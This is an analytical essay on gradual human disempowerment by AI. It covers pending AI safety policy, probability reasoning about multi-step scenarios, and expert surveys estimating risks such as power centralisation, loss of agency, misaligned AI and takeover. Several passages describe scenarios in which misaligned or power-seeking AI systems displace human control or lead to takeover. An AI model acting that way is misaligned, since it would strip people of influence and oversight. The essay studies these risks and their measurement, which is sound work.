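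None of the three proposals had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months.

The proposals also deal mainly with dangerous models. A drafting system that writes whatever a legislator asks for would probably pass any test for danger, even if it took over most of her job. Liability would discourage some careless delegation, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would give institutions more time to adapt, but neither would stop a ministry from handing its decisions to a system that worked. Krell's amendment addresses such delegation directly, but it would cover only lawmaking in California.

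On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had complained that Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides of the debate supported, such as audits. The Accord partly addresses this complaint, but because the commitments are voluntary, a company under pressure from a rival could presumably abandon them.

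Kapoor and Narayanan would be less supportive of mandatory approval for new models. They argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up, and that governments should spend more on helping schools, hospitals and power grids withstand attacks. They also worry that governments could gain new powers and keep them. Their own example of American restrictions on encryption software is fairly encouraging, since court rulings and later administrations eventually rolled those restrictions back.

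In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. This is evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, that no leading company can wait. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the pause, and its rivals had not promised to stop theirs.

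## How likely do researchers think these scenarios are?

Researchers on both sides of the debate call some gradual scenarios plausible, but they can mean different things by the word. They may mean only that a scenario is consistent with what we know. Alexander's economy of automated companies that trade with one another meets that standard, but so do many scenarios that nobody worries about. Researchers may instead mean that each step has a known cause, as when a factory owner closes the workers' clinic because the factory no longer needs them. Or they may mean that the scenario has a substantial probability, say one in ten, which would be enough to justify expensive precautions.

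Competition does push companies to automate, and oil money has probably helped some rulers ignore their citizens, but other forces could outweigh both effects, so this evidence does not show that the scenarios are likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in a scenario leading to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence, and they do not estimate how likely the whole scenario is.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thought the version with moderately misaligned AI deserved some consideration, but he was closer to thinking it might be plausible than to being convinced that it was. He could describe this scenario without contradicting himself, so he evidently uses "plausible" in a fairly strong sense, to mean more than consistent.

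### Why a detailed story is less likely than it sounds

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is more likely than not. Suppose an assembly loses control of its laws in five steps: AI systems become better than legislators at drafting, most members start to rely on them, the members lose the skill to judge a bill, voters fail to stop this in time, and nobody can reverse it later. If each step has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%.

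Each further detail makes a story less likely. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario begins in 2040 with a blackout across three continents, but a similar collapse could happen in another year or start with a bank failure. Christiano has warned that any precise vision of the future, including his own, will be highly unlikely. Readers can easily forget this, because details make a story easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question added that the Soviet Union would invade Poland first, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break alone.

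But a low probability for one story doesn't make the general outcome unlikely. The assembly might also lose control because one company owned all the drafting software, or because a war led it to hand its powers to an automated ministry. If these two scenarios had probabilities of 10% and 8%, and at most one of the three could happen, the total probability of losing control would be 35%. If they could happen together, it would be lower.

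Sceptics can also understate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of steps that aren't independent. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance and they are independent, the assembly has only about a 3% chance of losing control. But if all five depend mainly on whether AI becomes much better than people at making laws, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance could be close to 50%.

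### What 272 experts said about the next five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked 272 experts about several risks related to the gradual scenarios. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

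The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

Without new protections, the experts gave power centralisation an average 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm (uncertainty range 12.1% to 24.8%) and competitive dynamics 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). The ranges overlap too much to tell which is more dangerous. With protections, the figures fell to 11% and 7%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

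The study also covered loss of human agency and autonomy, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. With protections, its average estimated chance of causing catastrophic harm was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks were at 5% or more and this one was not among the five above 10%. Without protections, it was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which included power centralisation and competitive dynamics.

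### What counted as a catastrophe

None of these figures is the probability that people permanently lose control. The top level of harm, "catastrophic", included the worldwide collapse of democracy and "authoritarian lock-in", but also more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several types of harm, they should rate it by the most severe. An expert could therefore choose "catastrophic" for a risk they expected to cause huge financial losses but no political change.

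A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach this threshold, even if society was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues accept that the types of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be grouped with more than 100 million deaths.

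The names of the risks are also broader than they look. Competitive dynamics meant a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and did not directly cover the pressure on an ordinary insurer to stop checking its claims. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralisation as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair benefits and more inequality. Two experts explained their ratings with examples that don't fit Davidson's meaning of extreme power concentration. One cited the growing share of the American stock market that belongs to the ten largest companies, and the other cited the danger that big AI companies would force start-ups to close.

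Experts also had different dangers in mind when they rated loss of agency. One cited "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in" as the reason for giving a 10% chance of catastrophe without new protections and 5% with them. Another gave a 10% chance of harm one level below catastrophe, mainly because people who depend on AI for emotional support might kill themselves. Averaging the two answers doesn't estimate the likelihood of either danger.

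The first of these experts comes closest to saying how likely these scenarios are, but only for the years to 2030. Most gradual scenarios take longer, so an expert could give a low five-year estimate and still be very concerned about the century. Even if an assembly were certain to lose control in 2050, an expert who knew this might expect little harm from it by 2030. Another expert chose loss of agency as a top concern for a similar reason, expecting people to neglect it for the next five years even though those years might offer the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes.

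Readers also cannot add the risks together, because the risks are not independent. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new protections. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion.

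### Surveys about permanent outcomes

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), an older survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, asked about one gradual scenario more directly. They invited 135 researchers from organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, war, deliberate misuse, and both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

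The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. "Other scenarios" had the highest median estimate, at 20%. This supports Christiano's warning, because even when specialists assumed that a catastrophe had happened, they often doubted that anyone had yet described it.

Their answers don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Suppose a respondent thought that AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that, if it did, there was a 15% chance that it would happen through Christiano's first scenario. The scenario's overall probability would then be 1.5%. The survey is also now mainly of historical interest. It came before ChatGPT and before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, so anyone who expected institutions to stop needing people would probably have had to choose "other".

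A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), did ask about permanent disempowerment, but in the same question as extinction. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question did not distinguish between a sudden takeover and a slow decline.

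No large survey seems to have asked how likely people are to lose their influence permanently through gradual change alone. A useful question would have to specify whether everybody loses influence or only most people, whether the AI systems are misaligned, and the date by which the loss happens. It would also need to exclude a sudden takeover that follows the gradual decline, or ask about it separately, because Shulman and others expect such a decline to lead to a takeover.

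### Davidson's tenfold guess

Unlike most estimates, Davidson's guess separates some of these cases. After spending only a couple of days on the subject, he guessed that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

Davidson gave a ratio but no probabilities. If a reader thinks extreme power concentration has a 10% chance and a misalignment catastrophe 20%, his ratio gives about 1%, 2% or 3%, depending on whether the reader applies it to the smaller figure, the larger one or their total. If the result is 2% and already factors in the chance that developers solve alignment, the risk that remains after they solve it is higher. With a 50% chance of solving alignment, for example, it would be 4%.

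Davidson's guess leaves out the scenario he considered most distinctive, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He considers an outcome in which power passes to a few hundred people much more likely than one in which those few hundred also lose their influence. Someone with no shares in an AI company and no friends in government would lose her influence either way, so the tenfold difference is mostly about who would be left in control.

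### How much the estimates are worth

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers and to answer surveys about them. The Delphi researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others on the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 127 rated loss of agency, 80 rated power centralisation and 68 rated competitive dynamics. Specialists know more about their subject, but they may also have chosen it because it alarmed them. Concern about power centralisation did extend to the wider panel. When all the experts could choose three main concerns from the whole list, 23.5% chose it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

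Averages can also hide disagreement. If 64 of 80 experts gave a 5% chance and the other 16 gave 70%, the average would be 18%, an estimate that none of them made. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement, because there is no clear historical rate to start from.

The number of experts matters less if they have all read the same things. If fifty people give a scenario 10% because the same paper persuaded them, their estimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. One expert listed AI systems with their own goals as a top concern "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", the second name being Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the danger. The study's discussion of why power might stay concentrated draws on Kulveit and colleagues. The Delphi method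 also makes the estimates less independent, because experts read one another's reasons between rounds, sometimes with an AI-generated summary. Sharing reasons helps if one expert knows something the others have missed, but it makes their later agreement weaker evidence.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the question about AI advances in general, even though that broader question included every case the narrower one did. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers. But if mentioning a cause can double the median answer, a difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys means very little.

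The most serious weakness of these estimates is that nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Permanent disempowerment could happen only once, and people might not agree that it had. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, do. However, superforecasters earned those records on questions that resolved within a few years, so their lower estimates may not be more reliable for the rest of the century. Saeri and colleagues also consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard under which estimates of 2%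 and 18% would count as consistent.

Researchers could build a track record by forecasting the steps towards a loss of human influence rather than the final loss. They could estimate now how often officials will overrule AI recommendations in 2028, or how many of an insurer's claims staff will be able to work without its AI system, and check the answers two years later. Good forecasts would at least show who understood how fast people were giving up influence, though they would not prove that anyone could predict the end of it.
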